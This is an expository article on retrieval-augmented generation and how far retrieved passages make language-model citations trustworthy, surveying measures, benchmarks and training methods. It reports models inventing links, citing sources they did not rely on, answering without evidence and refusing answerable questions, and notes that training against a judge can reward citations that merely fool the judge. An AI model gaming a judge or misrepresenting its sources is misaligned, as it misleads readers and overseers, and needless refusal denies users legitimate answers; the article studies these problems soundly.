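# Retrieving evidence before generation to constrain language-model citations: what the design does and does not guarantee

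## What a citation can promise, and when it can be made

A citation in an AI-written answer points from a statement to a source so that a reader can check the statement. It is usually a marker at the end of a sentence that leads to a web page, a paper or a paragraph. Many systems now fetch source text before the model writes, so that the answer can draw on that text and cite it. Whether this makes the citations trustworthy depends on what readers expect a citation to guarantee and on when the system attaches it.

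### How a language model writes, and what retrieval adds

A large language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The system picks a token, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text, as *Large Language Models* (Wollowski, 2024) describes. Unless the designers add another mechanism, the system produces a citation marker such as "[A]" like any other token, because it was a likely continuation of the text.

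The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are numbers adjusted during training on a very large body of text. The parameters retain traces of facts in that text. The textbook chapter *Retrieval-Based Models* uses the location of the Louvre as an example, and places such knowledge mainly in the network's feedforward layers. A model without documents can therefore state where the Louvre is, but it has no page to cite. The training text also contains errors and half-truths, as *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) notes.

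If a user asks for sources anyway, the loop produces text formatted like references. In *MagTrace*, Sun and Peng (2026) had a model report the magnetic order of 18 materials from memory, with citations. For 25% of the orders they could check, the model cited titles that led to no indexed paper. When a cited paper existed and had an abstract, the abstract contradicted the claim for 17% of citations, compared with 7% for an agent that searched the literature first.

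Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, adds a search step. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, cut Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words. A retriever turned the question and each passage into vectors, scored every passage by the inner product of the two, and handed the best few to a generator. In one of their two versions, the probability of an answer y to a question x is

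p(y | x) ≈ ∏ᵢ Σ_z p(z | x) · p(yᵢ | x, z, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)

Here z runs over the top passages, and p(z | x) is the retriever's weight on a passage. The last factor is the generator's probability for the next token, given the question, that passage and the text so far. Later systems commonly drop the sum and put several labelled passages into the model's input.

Retrieved passages shift the probabilities of the model's output, but its parameters still influence what it generates. Lewis and colleagues found that, on one set of questions, their system answered correctly 11.8% of the time when no retrieved passage contained the answer. It must have used clues in the passages or what it learned in training, and a citation marker would look the same in either case. As Schreieder, Schopf and Färber point out in *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, standard RAG supplies no citation markers, so designers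 have to add a mechanism for them.

### Six properties of a citation

In an invented example, a user asks when the Harlow Bridge opened to cars, and the retriever returns two passages from a page about it. Passage A reads, "The Harlow Bridge opened to rail traffic in 1931 and to cars in 1934." Passage B reads, "Its main span is 412 metres." The model answers, "The bridge opened to cars in 1931 [A]." This is false, because 1931 is the year the bridge opened to rail traffic. But the source is real, concerns the right bridge, and contains both the word "cars" and the year 1931. A reader who follows the marker will see 1931 straight away and may well check no further.

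The example goes wrong in one particular way, and citations can go wrong in others. It helps to separate six properties:

1. Existence: the source is real and the marker leads to it.
2. Quotation: any words that the answer presents as the source's own are in the source.
3. Support: a reader who accepts the source would have to accept the claim as stated.
4. Completeness: every claim that needs a source has one, and its citations together cover all of it.
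5. Reliance: the source causally influenced what the model wrote.
6. Source quality: the source is accurate, and suited to the question.

The Harlow answer has the first property but lacks the third, a common combination. In an audit of biomedical research agents, *OpenBioRQ* (2026) reports that 13.0% of the PubMed identifiers led to the wrong paper, as did 20.3% of the clinical-trial identifiers. A program that only tests whether links resolve would miss these errors.

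Exact quotation does not guarantee that the source supports the claim either. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026) describes a design in which every claim comes with a document identifier and a verbatim snippet, and software can enforce the copying. But the snippet "opened to rail traffic in 1931" would satisfy that rule even if it were attached to the false sentence about cars.

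Citations can also be incomplete, which is harder to notice. In *Citation Failure*, Buchmann and Gurevych (2025) give the example of a question about the date of a coup in the capital of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. One document names Kinshasa as the capital, and another reports a coup in Kinshasa on 28 March 2004. An answer that gives this date and cites only the second document is correct, but a reader cannot confirm it from that document alone. They call this citation failure and distinguish it from response failure, in which the answer itself is wrong and no choice of citation could fix it.

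Reliance is the hardest of the six to see from outside, because a model may produce "Berlin" from training memory and then cite a passage that happens to agree. The output is identical to one that came from the passage. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call this post-rationalization in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) puts the rate at 10.7% across four datasets.

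An answer can have all five of these properties and still lack the sixth, accuracy. Suppose a misprint in passage A gave 1943 as the year the bridge opened to cars. A model could draw on the passage, quote it exactly, and write "The bridge opened to cars in 1943 [A]", with every other claim in the answer properly cited. All five properties would hold, but the claim would be false. This is possible because the five properties concern only the answer, the model and the text of the source, and accuracy depends on whether the source is right about the world.

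Real cases follow the same pattern. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, asked a search-equipped model in August 2026 whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. The model said yes and cited an article on PayPal's own website. The article was genuine and official but out of date, because Enrique Lores had taken over on 1 March.

The problem is worse for retracted papers, because their text stays the same while their standing changes. Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, tested nine free tools in mid-2025 on the topics of 15 retracted articles. Each tool included between 2 and 8 of the 15 in its overviews without a warning. Knowledge from training does little to prevent this. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three offline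 models the titles and abstracts of 161 prominent retracted articles, and in more than 80% of cases the models incorrectly classified the article as not retracted.

A source can also be accurate enough but of the wrong kind, such as a personal blog cited in answer to a medical question. *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) scored 761,495 citations from ten search-augmented models on whether the sentence reflects the page, whether that type of source suits the subject, and whether the page's purpose fits the question. Of all citations, 19.8% failed only on the type of source. Just 0.42% failed on all three criteria, the rate expected if the three kinds of failure were independent. A language model did the scoring, and its verdicts agreed well with those of human annotators. On this evidence, checking whether a sentence matches the page gives almost no indication of whether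 the page was a sensible one to cite.

### What counts as support

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) defines a more exact test of support than "the source backs it up". Later benchmarks adopted this test, called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS). A statement s is attributable to P, the parts of a source that the system supplies with it, if an ordinary hearer would affirm the sentence "According to P, s".

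The hearer judges the statement together with its context. In one example, a dialogue about George Harrison's first solo album ends with the reply "he was 25 years old". Nobody can judge that reply alone, so the test applies to its full meaning, that Harrison was 25 when the album "Wonderwall Music" came out. A passage that gives his birth date as 25 February 1943 and the album's release as November 1968 supports this without stating his age, because the test allows inference, including simple arithmetic.

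Annotators first see the output without the source and say whether they can understand it, so that they don't use the source to fill gaps in the output. They then see the source and say whether it supports *all* of the information in the output. Misleading wording, missing context or a single altered detail is enough for a "no".

The Harlow answer fails this test because of a single digit. The sentence "Cars first crossed the bridge three years after trains did" would pass, even though it shares almost no words with passage A.

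The AIS test does not always give a clear answer. Rashkin and colleagues give the running times of three films and ask whether they support a total of 558 minutes for the "Lord of the Rings" trilogy. The sum is right, but the hearer has to know already that those three films make up the trilogy. Judges can reasonably differ on how much background knowledge to allow, and the study used five annotators for each example. AIS also deliberately excludes the quality of the source. It takes P as given and covers only what follows from it.

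### Citation recall and precision

Support is a verdict on one claim. To score a whole answer, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, defined two proportions:

citation recall = claims that their citations fully support ÷ claims that need a source

citation precision = citations that contribute to full support ÷ all citations

They treat every statement about the external world as needing a source, however obvious. A citation contributes if it fully supports its claim alone. If no single citation fully supports the claim but the citations together do, each one that supports part of it also contributes.

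Consider an answer of three sentences about the bridge:

- "The Harlow Bridge opened to rail traffic in 1931 and has a main span of 412 metres [A][B]."
- "The bridge opened to cars in 1931 [A]."
- "Trains were the first to use it."

Passages A and B each support a different half of the opening sentence, so the sentence counts towards recall and both citations count towards precision. The sentence about cars has one citation, which does not support it. The closing sentence follows from passage A but cites nothing, so it counts against recall just as a false sentence would. Recall is 1/3 and precision is 2/3.

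Attaching [A][B] to the closing sentence raises recall to 2/3 but lowers precision to 3/5, because passage A is sufficient support on its own and passage B adds nothing.

Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, turned this into a procedure that a computer can run, in a benchmark called ALCE. They write φ(P, s) = 1 when a support checker, a model that judges whether one text entails another, finds that P entails s. A sentence s with citations C has a recall of 1 if C is not empty and φ(C, s) = 1. A citation c in C is irrelevant if both of these hold:

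φ(c, s) = 0 and φ(C without c, s) = 1

A citation c has a precision of 1 if its sentence has a recall of 1 and c is not irrelevant. An answer's recall is the average over its sentences, and its precision is the average over its citations. Any mistakes the checker makes affect both scores.

An answer can score well on both measures without being good. Gao and colleagues point out that a system could get almost perfect scores by returning the top retrieved passage as its answer and citing that same passage. Studies also don't all use the terms in the same way. Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, compute recall against a fixed list of correct citations instead of the claims in the answer, so their figures are not comparable with ALCE's.

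### When the evidence arrives, and when the citations do

Designers face two questions of timing. One is whether the source text reaches the model before or after it writes. The other is whether the citations come before the text, with it or after it. An answer to one question leaves the other largely open:

| | Citations before the text | Citations with the text | Citations after the text |
|---|---|---|---|
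| Evidence before the text | Select-first generation: the system chooses spans, then writes from them | Inline citation: the model writes sentence and marker in one pass | Passages in view, citations later: the model writes unmarked text, then a second step attaches sources |
| Evidence after the text | No design: there is nothing yet to select | Citation from memory: the model writes references, and someone looks them up | Post-hoc grounding: a search seeks sources for a finished text |

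Every system in the upper row is retrieve-then-generate. This includes systems that search while writing, since they retrieve each passage before writing the sentence that uses it.

The upper right cell is easy to miss, partly because the usual classifications sort designs by one criterion at a time. Schreieder and colleagues sort mainly by when the evidence arrives, which would group this cell with inline citation. Saxena and colleagues sort by when the citations arrive, which would group it with post-hoc grounding. A product in this cell can truthfully advertise that its model read the sources before answering, even though a separate process adds the citation markers.

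*A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* offers a direct comparison of the two neighbouring cells.

In this 2025 paper, researchers had Llama-3.1-70B answer ALCE questions with inline citations, then removed the citations and had a much smaller model add new ones to the same text. Citation recall fell from 61.4 to 54.8, and precision rose from 58.1 to 65.9. Answers from a second large model, Mixtral-8x22B, showed the same pattern. Both the citing model and the timing of citation changed, so the comparison cannot show which caused the shift. It does show that an answer's text alone does not determine its citation scores.

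The harder dispute is over whether a citation shows what the model relied on. Wallat and colleagues hold that citations from a second, independent retrieval step are unfaithful by design, because they do not reflect how the model arrived at the answer. The argument is sound for that kind of step. If the model writes "The bridge opened to cars in 1934" and a search then matches the sentence to passage A, the match does not show whether 1934 came from the passage or from training memory. But citations can also be added to a finished answer without a new search. *C²-Cite* (2026) describes methods that trace the answer's sources through the model's hidden states or attention patterns, which record the computation that produced the text. These citations could show what the model relied on, if the internal signals are a good guide to what influenced the output.

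## Retrieval: what is settled before the model writes

In a retrieve-then-generate system, the retrieved passages determine which documents an answer can cite and limit how many answers can be both correct and supported.

### From documents to numbered passages

The system first cuts its documents into passages, before any user asks a question. For a test built on a Minecraft wiki, *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) cut 2,642 pages into 11,612 passages of about 1,500 characters each.

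Cutting a page into passages loses information. Passage B in the Harlow example reads "Its main span is 412 metres", and without the page title nobody can tell which bridge "its" refers to. Rainey, Acar and Sezer (2026), in *SPIRE*, describe the same problem with list items that lose their heading and table cells that lose their row and column labels. Their system gives every element of a web page a stable address, such as [0,0,1,0] for the text of a first paragraph, and adds the title and headings to each sentence before indexing it. The sentence keeps its address through every later step, so a citation can point to an exact place in the stored page.

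Suppose a user has been asking about the Harlow Bridge and then types, "When could people first drive across it?" A small model may rewrite this as a search query that makes sense alone, such as "When could people first drive across the Harlow Bridge?" The system can then match the query to passages in two ways. Keyword search, usually with the scoring formula BM25, favours passages that contain the query's words and gives rare words more weight. Passage A contains "cars" but not "drive", so a tourist page that recommends the drive across the bridge might rank above it. Vector search, the method Lewis and colleagues used, can match "drive" with "cars".

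Many systems run both searches and merge the two rankings. A common method, reciprocal rank fusion, scores each passage d as

score(d) = 1 / (60 + keyword rank) + 1 / (60 + vector rank)

where 60 is a customary constant. If passage A comes third in the keyword list and first in the vector list, it scores 1/63 + 1/61, or about 0.0323. A tourist page in first and tenth place scores about 0.0307, so passage A wins. A reranker, a second and slower model, may then reorder the best candidates, but it cannot bring back a passage that both searches missed.

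Finally, the system numbers the top few passages and places them in the model's input. Itai, Hasegawa and colleagues (2026), in *LIT-RAGBench*, write the whole process as

x = f(q), C = R(x), y = G(τ, q, C)

Here f turns the question q into a search query x, and the retriever R returns the passages C. The generator G writes the answer y from the instructions τ, the question and those passages, without access to the rest of the collection.

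### Why a numbered source must exist

Suppose the system supplies five passages and accepts only the markers [1] to [5]. When the model has finished, software replaces each of these markers with a link to the stored document and deletes any other marker, such as [7]. Every remaining citation leads to a real document, even if the model picked its numbers at random, because the guarantee comes from the software.

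Existence is the only one of the six properties that this step can guarantee. A citation number picked at random would point to a real document, but that document would rarely support the sentence. A real document may also be unsuitable for the question. The guarantee covers only the citation markers, not sources named in the text. If the model writes "According to the Harlow Trust's annual report, the bridge opened to cars in 1934 [1]", the marker points to a real document, but the annual report may not exist. The guarantee also applies only to the stored copy, since the live page can change or disappear later.

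### Links that the model writes itself

The guarantee no longer holds if the model writes web addresses or titles freely, because it can then combine a real domain name with a plausible path that never existed.

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, measured how often this happens. They took the answers that ten commercial systems from 2025 gave to 100 research questions, extracted the web addresses and requested each page. They counted an address as dead if the connection failed or the server returned an error other than "403", which often means only that a site blocks automated visitors. They looked up each dead address in the Wayback Machine, a large archive of web pages, and classed it as invented if the archive had no copy. A copy showed that the page had once existed.

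Six of the ten systems show the range:

| System | Addresses | Dead | Dead and never archived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4o search preview | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 5.4% |

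Across all ten systems, the rate of invented addresses ran from 3.0% to 13.3%. The two research agents, which search in many steps and write long reports, had a pooled rate of 10.7%, compared with 4.8% for the eight models with ordinary search. But Google's agent supplied almost three quarters of the agents' addresses, so the pooled rate mostly reflects its results. OpenAI's agent had a lower rate than every search model except the two Claude models, so the audit doesn't show that agents in general invent more addresses. Rao and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's agent may cite only pages it has opened, though they could not inspect the product to check.

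None of the dead addresses from four OpenAI search models had an archived copy, as would be expected if the models had composed those addresses instead of copying them from search results. In a second test, three newer models produced 168,021 addresses in answer to expert questions from 32 fields, and 8.2% of the addresses were dead. The share ranged from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology.

The researchers call their rates of invention lower bounds. I would not rely on that description, because a real page that the archive never saved counts as invented, which pushes the rates up.

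Checking links after the model writes can remove most of the dead ones. On a sample of 435 questions, a link-checking tool reduced the share of dead addresses from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tool could not classify another 10–20% of addresses, mostly because of paywalls and blocked visits. A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, kept producing addresses that the tool had already flagged. A working link can also lead to the wrong paper, as happened with PubMed identifiers in the biomedical audit. Citing a numbered passage avoids that error too, in the sense that the link always leads to text the model was given.

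### The ceiling that retrieval sets

Suppose retrieval finds the needed passage for 80 of 100 questions. The model may still answer some of the other 20 correctly from memory, but nothing in the retrieved text supports those answers. At most 80 answers can therefore be both correct and supported by the retrieved text, however well the model cites. In general,

P(correct and supported) = P(found) × P(correct and supported | found) ≤ P(found)

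If the model handles 90% of the 80 questions properly, the total is 72.

When an answer needs several facts, retrieval succeeds only if it finds all of them. Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, tested retrieval on questions that each need two to four facts from different news articles. With ten passages per question, the retriever found at least one needed fact for 82% of questions, but every needed fact for only 19%. A designer who counts any relevant passage as a success would overestimate the maximum share of questions the model could fully answer from the retrieved passages by a factor of more than four.

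The 19% is a strict ceiling only if every listed fact is necessary and no other passage states it. Given ten passages, GPT-5 correctly answered 60% of a sample of 50 of these questions. Some of those answers may have been supported by passages the annotators had not listed, and others may have come from memory or luck, but accuracy alone can't distinguish them.

Single facts are much easier to find. In the Minecraft test, the right passage was among the five retrieved for 91.0% of the 700 answerable questions. This figure is inflated because Thakur and colleagues kept only questions for which a similar, wider search had already found the answer.

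Retrieving more text makes the needed evidence more likely to reach the model, but the amount required can be large. In another test, Banerjee and colleagues hid two needed lines in a text of one million characters. The search had to return 920 lines, more than a fifth of the text, before it included both. The search method also matters, and vector search is not always better than keyword search. *Beyond Top-K* (2026) reports that vector search failed to get the needed evidence to the model for 13 of 51 questions, while keyword search failed for 7.

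### When the passages do not contain the answer

When the retrieved passages don't contain enough information to answer a question, a system that promises sourced answers should abstain, meaning decline to answer. To do so, it needs a test it can apply before it has written an answer. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines context as sufficient if some plausible answer to the question exists given the information in it. The answer need not be true, because the test concerns only what the passages contain.

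One study found that the leading models of 2024 answered correctly in 35–62% of cases where the retrieved passages lacked enough information to answer the question. Some of these were yes/no questions, which a guess gets right half the time. In others, the model filled a gap from memory. Such answers are correct, but the retrieved passages cannot fully support them. In many of the remaining cases, the models gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining.

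The models also abstained less often when given passages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84.1% without passages to 52% with them, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's fell from 100% to 18.6%. Part of the decrease is desirable, because the passages answer some of the questions.

To isolate the undesirable part, Thakur and colleagues asked models 300 questions about additions to Minecraft that were missing from their copy of the wiki. Across 27 models, the average rate of correct abstention was 17.1% without retrieval and 56.4% with one search, but fell to 46.4% when the models could request up to two more searches. One question was how many armour points copper horse armour provides; the correct answer is 4. The retrieved pages listed leather, iron, gold and diamond armour, and Qwen3 32B replied that copper armour was not a recognised item and would provide 0 points. The pages support neither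 claim, because an item missing from a list may still exist.

Models are far better at detecting that an answer is missing when the passages are plainly off the subject. In *Automating Multi-Hop RAG Evaluation via TRIAD* (2026), three models received five irrelevant documents per question and detected that the answer was missing in 94% to over 99% of cases. But a search engine returns the closest matches it has, and these often resemble an answer. This may be why better search can make abstention worse. Adding query rewriting and reranking lowered correct abstention for all 12 models that Thakur and colleagues tested, though they did not establish the cause.

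Itai and colleagues tested how well models abstain when simply told to. The questions were about fictional companies, so the models could not answer from memory. On the 60 English questions without adequate evidence, GPT-5 responded correctly to 93.3% and Claude Sonnet 4 to 96.7%. Claude also declined 37.0% of the questions it could have answered, compared with 9.3% for GPT-5.

*RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) set a harder task: models had to decline and name what was wrong with the evidence. The best scores were 73.0% with one document and 47.4% with several. Here too, caution led to unnecessary refusals. GPT-4o missed only 4.3% of the single-document cases that called for a refusal, but it refused more than 60% of the answerable questions.

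Commercial products differ widely in how often they answer questions that their documents don't cover. Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026), in *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, loaded the same 1,000 documents into three products and asked each one 18 such questions, three times each. CustomGPT.ai answered anyway in 16.7% of trials, OpenAI's product in 22.2%, and Google's in 98.1%, even though Google's had explicit instructions to decline. The researchers work for CustomGPT.ai, and 18 questions is a small sample, but a gap this wide is unlikely to be chance. Of the 53 answers Google's product gave, 33 were correct, so a customer who graded only for accuracy would count most of them as successes.

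The problem can also be addressed in training. *Regime Boundary Alignment for Evidence-Gated Question Answering* (2026) attributes it to training that rewards answers and never penalises unsupported ones. It proposes training on matched versions of each question, with supporting, conflicting and missing evidence. The resulting models abstained when retrieval failed, with no measurable loss of accuracy elsewhere. Passages that contain only part of the answer remain an open problem.

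Other abstention training has been less selective. One such model, Trust-Align 3B, raised correct abstention in the Minecraft test from 35.7% to 89.3%, but attempted only 43.6% of the answerable questions. A third approach leaves the writing model unchanged and uses a classifier to read its internal activations. In *Knowing Before Answering* (2026), such a classifier sorted evidence into sufficient, insufficient and conflicting more accurately than prompting did, across 16 models. The activations apparently contain information about gaps in the evidence that the models' answers don't reflect.

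### When passages conflict or are wrong

Suppose the retriever also returns a passage from another website: "Cars have used the Harlow Bridge since 1936." The model could answer 1934 and cite the first page, or answer 1936 and cite the second, and either citation would fully support its answer. A reader who sees only one of these answers won't learn that the sources disagree. The model could report both dates with both sources, but retrieval doesn't ensure that it will. When Itai and colleagues planted contradictions, Claude Sonnet 4 noticed every one, while many other models relied on a single source. They used only three such questions, so this result is mostly anecdotal.

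A single wrong passage with nothing to contradict it is harder to catch. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, took passages that answered a question and swapped in a false answer, for example by changing the singer Tami Lynn to Anne Archer. The models received the altered passage along with four others that did not contain the answer. Three small models, instructed to abstain if the context was insufficient, answered at most 3% of questions when the evidence was missing. With the altered passage they answered 41.6%, and 63% of those answers repeated the planted error. Larger models may do better, but a false passage can still contain enough information to answer the question, so the instruction to abstain does not apply to it. An answer that named Anne Archer and cited the altered passage would pass any test of whether the source supports the answer.

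Setiawan also tried comparing each answer with the model's answer without passages, and abstaining if the two conflicted. This cut the answers to misleading questions to 13.3%, but it also cut the answers to questions with good passages from 79.3% to 33.4%, because the model's memory was often wrong when the passage was right.

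## Writing the answer and its citation markers together

Once the passages are in the model's input, the simplest design is to have the model cite them as it writes. Gao and colleagues instructed the model to answer only from the search results, cite between one and three of them in every sentence, and cite no more than the sentence needs. They included two worked examples to show the format. *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) lists Perplexity and ChatGPT's search mode among the products that cite in this way.

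### The marker is one more token

Suppose the prompt contains passages A and B about the Harlow Bridge, and the model has written "The bridge opened to cars in". The model might give "1934" a probability of 0.85 and "1931" a probability of 0.10, since passage A contains both years. In one run out of ten, the system picks "1931". The instruction and the examples make a citation marker likely at this point, and only passage A mentions cars or 1931, so "[A]" gets a high probability, as it would have after "1934".

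The text of passage A affects the choice of marker through attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens when it computes the next one. This is why the model writes [A] and not [B]. But the computation only produces probabilities for the next token. No step tests whether passage A supports the sentence, and the model has already written the year when it reaches the marker. A better model might give "[A]" a low probability after the false sentence, but the sentence would then remain in the answer without a citation. *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (Qian, Fan and colleagues, 2024) describes the method as treating citations "as regular tokens". Software can still guarantee that the marker leads to a real passage, but whether it is the right passage depends on what the model has learned.

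### WebGPT and ALCE

OpenAI built one of the earliest systems of this kind, *WebGPT*. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to use a text-only browser through commands such as "search", "scroll" and "quote". The quote command stored an extract only if software found those words on the current page. When browsing ended, the model received the question and the stored extracts, and wrote an answer with numbered references to them. The extracts therefore matched the source pages, but the model could attach any of them to any sentence.

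The training used about 6,000 demonstrations by people and about 21,500 comparisons in which people chose the better of two answers. The researchers used the comparisons to train a reward model, which predicts how much a person would like an answer. The best version of WebGPT wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one with the highest predicted score. People preferred its answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time.

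References made this training practical, because checking a claim against an extract is much easier than researching it from scratch. But Nakano and colleagues warned that the method rewards a model for choosing references that the judges will find convincing, even if those references misrepresent the evidence as a whole. In one example they give of WebGPT relying on a poor source, it was asked whether a wish made in a dream will come true, and it answered that the power of thought can make wishes come true.

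Two years later, Gao and colleagues tested what prompting alone could do. Their ALCE benchmark has three sets of questions. ASQA contains ambiguous factual questions, ELI5 contains "how" and "why" questions from Reddit, and QAMPARI asks for lists, such as the films of one actor. Schreieder and colleagues found nine later studies that reused the benchmark. The original results were as follows, with recall before precision:

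| Model | ASQA | ELI5 | QAMPARI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 73.6 / 72.5 | 51.1 / 50.0 | 20.5 / 20.9 |
| GPT-4 | 68.5 / 75.6 | 44.0 / 50.1 | 25.9 / 27.0 |
| LLaMA-2-70B-Chat | 62.9 / 61.3 | 38.3 / 37.9 | 15.1 / 15.6 |
| Vicuna-13B | 51.1 / 50.1 | 15.6 / 19.6 | 12.5 / 13.4 |
| LLaMA-13B | 10.6 / 15.4 | 3.1 / 5.3 | 6.7 / 7.1 |

The bottom two rows are evidence that using a passage and citing it are at least partly separate skills, though the models are long out of date. Vicuna-13B is LLaMA-13B with further training to follow instructions. On ASQA, this training raised the correctness score only from 26.9 to 31.9 but increased citation recall almost fivefold. The original LLaMA models could copy facts out of the passages, but they often cited the wrong passage or none.

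Citation problems also persisted with better passages. When ChatGPT received five passages chosen to cover as much of the known answer as possible, its correctness on ELI5 rose from 12.0 to 21.3, but its citation recall rose only from 51.1 to 57.8. Replacing five full passages with summaries of ten made its ASQA answers slightly more correct but lowered their citation recall to 68.9, because the summaries lose detail.

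Gao and colleagues also had ChatGPT write four answers to each question and kept the one that their support checker scored highest. On the ASQA answers that people also judged, recall rose by 8.6 points (from 75.3 to 83.9) according to the checker, but by 4.6 points (from 74.7 to 79.3) according to the human judges. Selecting answers by a checker's score improves the citations, but it also favours answers that the checker scores too high.

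### Training models to cite

In 2023 there was little training data with citations. Developers have since used language models to produce it, and the results depend heavily on how they did so. Qian and colleagues trained six open models on 43,579 cited answers written by GPT-3 and measured citation F1, the harmonic mean of citation recall and precision. All six models improved on test questions from the same dataset and on ELI5. On ASQA, the two older Llama 2 models improved, but the other four got worse, with Llama-3-8B falling from 66.1 to 55.7. The training answers themselves had a recall of only 73.8 and a precision of 69.5, so the models had learned partly from bad citations.

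#### LongCite

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *LongCite*, tried to produce cleaner examples for questions about long documents. They had noticed that asking for citations made the answers worse. All seven models they tested scored lower on correctness when told to cite, with losses from 1% for Claude 3 Sonnet to 14% for Llama-3.1-8B. They therefore built each training example in stages:

1. A model, GLM-4, reads a document, invents a question about it and answers without citations.
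2. A search uses each sentence of the answer to find related chunks of the document, each 128 tokens long.
3. GLM-4 adds citations to those chunks without changing the answer.
4. GLM-4 narrows each citation to the sentences that support the statement.
5. Software discards the example if fewer than 20% of its statements have a citation.

This produced 44,600 examples, with documents of up to 128,000 tokens. The researchers then trained two small models to reproduce the answers with their markers in a single pass. The training raises the probability of each token in the example, including those in the markers, but has no reward for support. GLM-4 compares statements with sources while preparing the data, and the trained models imitate the results. Because GLM-4 added the markers to finished answers, the markers show where support can be found, which may differ from what the answer was based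 on.

LongCite-8B outperformed the pipeline that had made its training data, with an average citation F1 of 72.0 against 65.8. GPT-4o reached 65.6. LongCite-8B's citations were also more exact, averaging 85 tokens against GPT-4o's 220. GPT-4o did the scoring and gave half a point of recall for partial support, so these figures are not comparable with ALCE's. On one of the test sets, human judges gave LongCite-8B a recall of 79.6 and a precision of 88.9, compared with 61.2 and 67.5 for GLM-4.

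The form of the citation markers affected performance. When the researchers built the training examples by retrieving single sentences, the citations became long strings of scattered numbers. A model trained on these examples had an F1 of 50.1 on one test set, while the same model trained on the original examples, which cite ranges of adjacent sentences, had an F1 of 63.6.

Models trained on answers with citation markers also gave more correct answers than models trained on the same answers without them. The average score rose from 67.6 to 71.7 for the 8B model and from 65.6 to 70.4 for the 9B model. The paper's text gives gains of 16% and 28%, but those are the results for government reports alone. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the citation numbers help the model keep track of which parts of a long document it has covered.

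#### C2-Cite

The training in LongCite leaves the marker itself as it was. In an ordinary model, a marker such as [3] has the same embedding, the vector that represents a token inside the model, in every prompt, although it refers to a different document each time. Yu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *C2-Cite*, replaced this embedding with the average of the embeddings of all N tokens in the document:

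cᵢ = (e₁ + e₂ + … + e_N) / N

As the model writes, a small classifier reads its internal state and predicts whether a marker comes next. If so, the system converts that state into a vector z and compares it with the average of every document:

p = softmax(C · z)

The rows of C are the document averages, and p gives the probability of each marker. This design compares the text with the passages, but only roughly, because an average ignores word order. If the two years in passage A were swapped, the passage would contain the same tokens and, as the method is described, have the same average. The comparison can identify the passage about the Harlow Bridge, cars and 1931, but not which year belongs to the cars.

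Training penalises the model for putting a marker in the wrong place, citing the wrong document, or giving earlier markers too little attention as it continues. No penalty depends on whether the document supports the sentence. With Llama-3-8B and the synthetic dataset SynSciQA++, the method reached an average F1 of 53.2 on the three ALCE sets, compared with 32.8 for ordinary training on the same data and 50.3 for Front, the best earlier system in the comparison. Most of the benefit came from the new embeddings. Restoring the standard ones lowered F1 on ASQA from 75.3 to 48.8.

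Average correctness also rose, from 22.1 with ordinary training to 24.3, but correctness on the list questions fell from 16.0 to 13.8. The untrained model scored 18.6 on those questions with prompting alone.

Yu and colleagues also report that ordinary training on cited answers made answers less correct than training on the same data without citations, the opposite of the LongCite result. They suspect that the markers disrupt patterns the model learned earlier. Banerjee and colleagues found that requiring citations in the prompt raised accuracy for two of three recent models, by 14 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Whether citing helps or harms an answer seems to depend on the model and the task.

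#### Rewarding support

Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries answers and is trained towards those that score higher, can reward citations that support their claims. In *DR Tulu* (2025), one part of the reward is the share of cited labels that exist. For each claim with citations, a language model also judges whether the cited text supports it fully (1), partly (0.5) or not at all (0), and whether the text is relevant. A claim without citations scores 1 if the judge decides it needs none, and 0 otherwise.

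*MCite-RL* (2026) compares training with and without a citation reward in a system that also works with images. Citation precision kept rising with the citation reward, but rose only slightly and soon levelled off when the reward covered only other goals. The ALCE experiment with four answers suggests some caution, since a model trained against a judge can also learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. The SelfCite method addresses reliance instead, through the effects of removing passages.

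### Right answers with incomplete citations

ALCE's scores mix response failure, where the answer is wrong, with citation failure, where a correct answer has incomplete citations. A designer would need to improve the answer to fix the first and the citation markers to fix the second. Buchmann and Gurevych therefore built CiteControl, a benchmark that scores citations only where the answer is correct.

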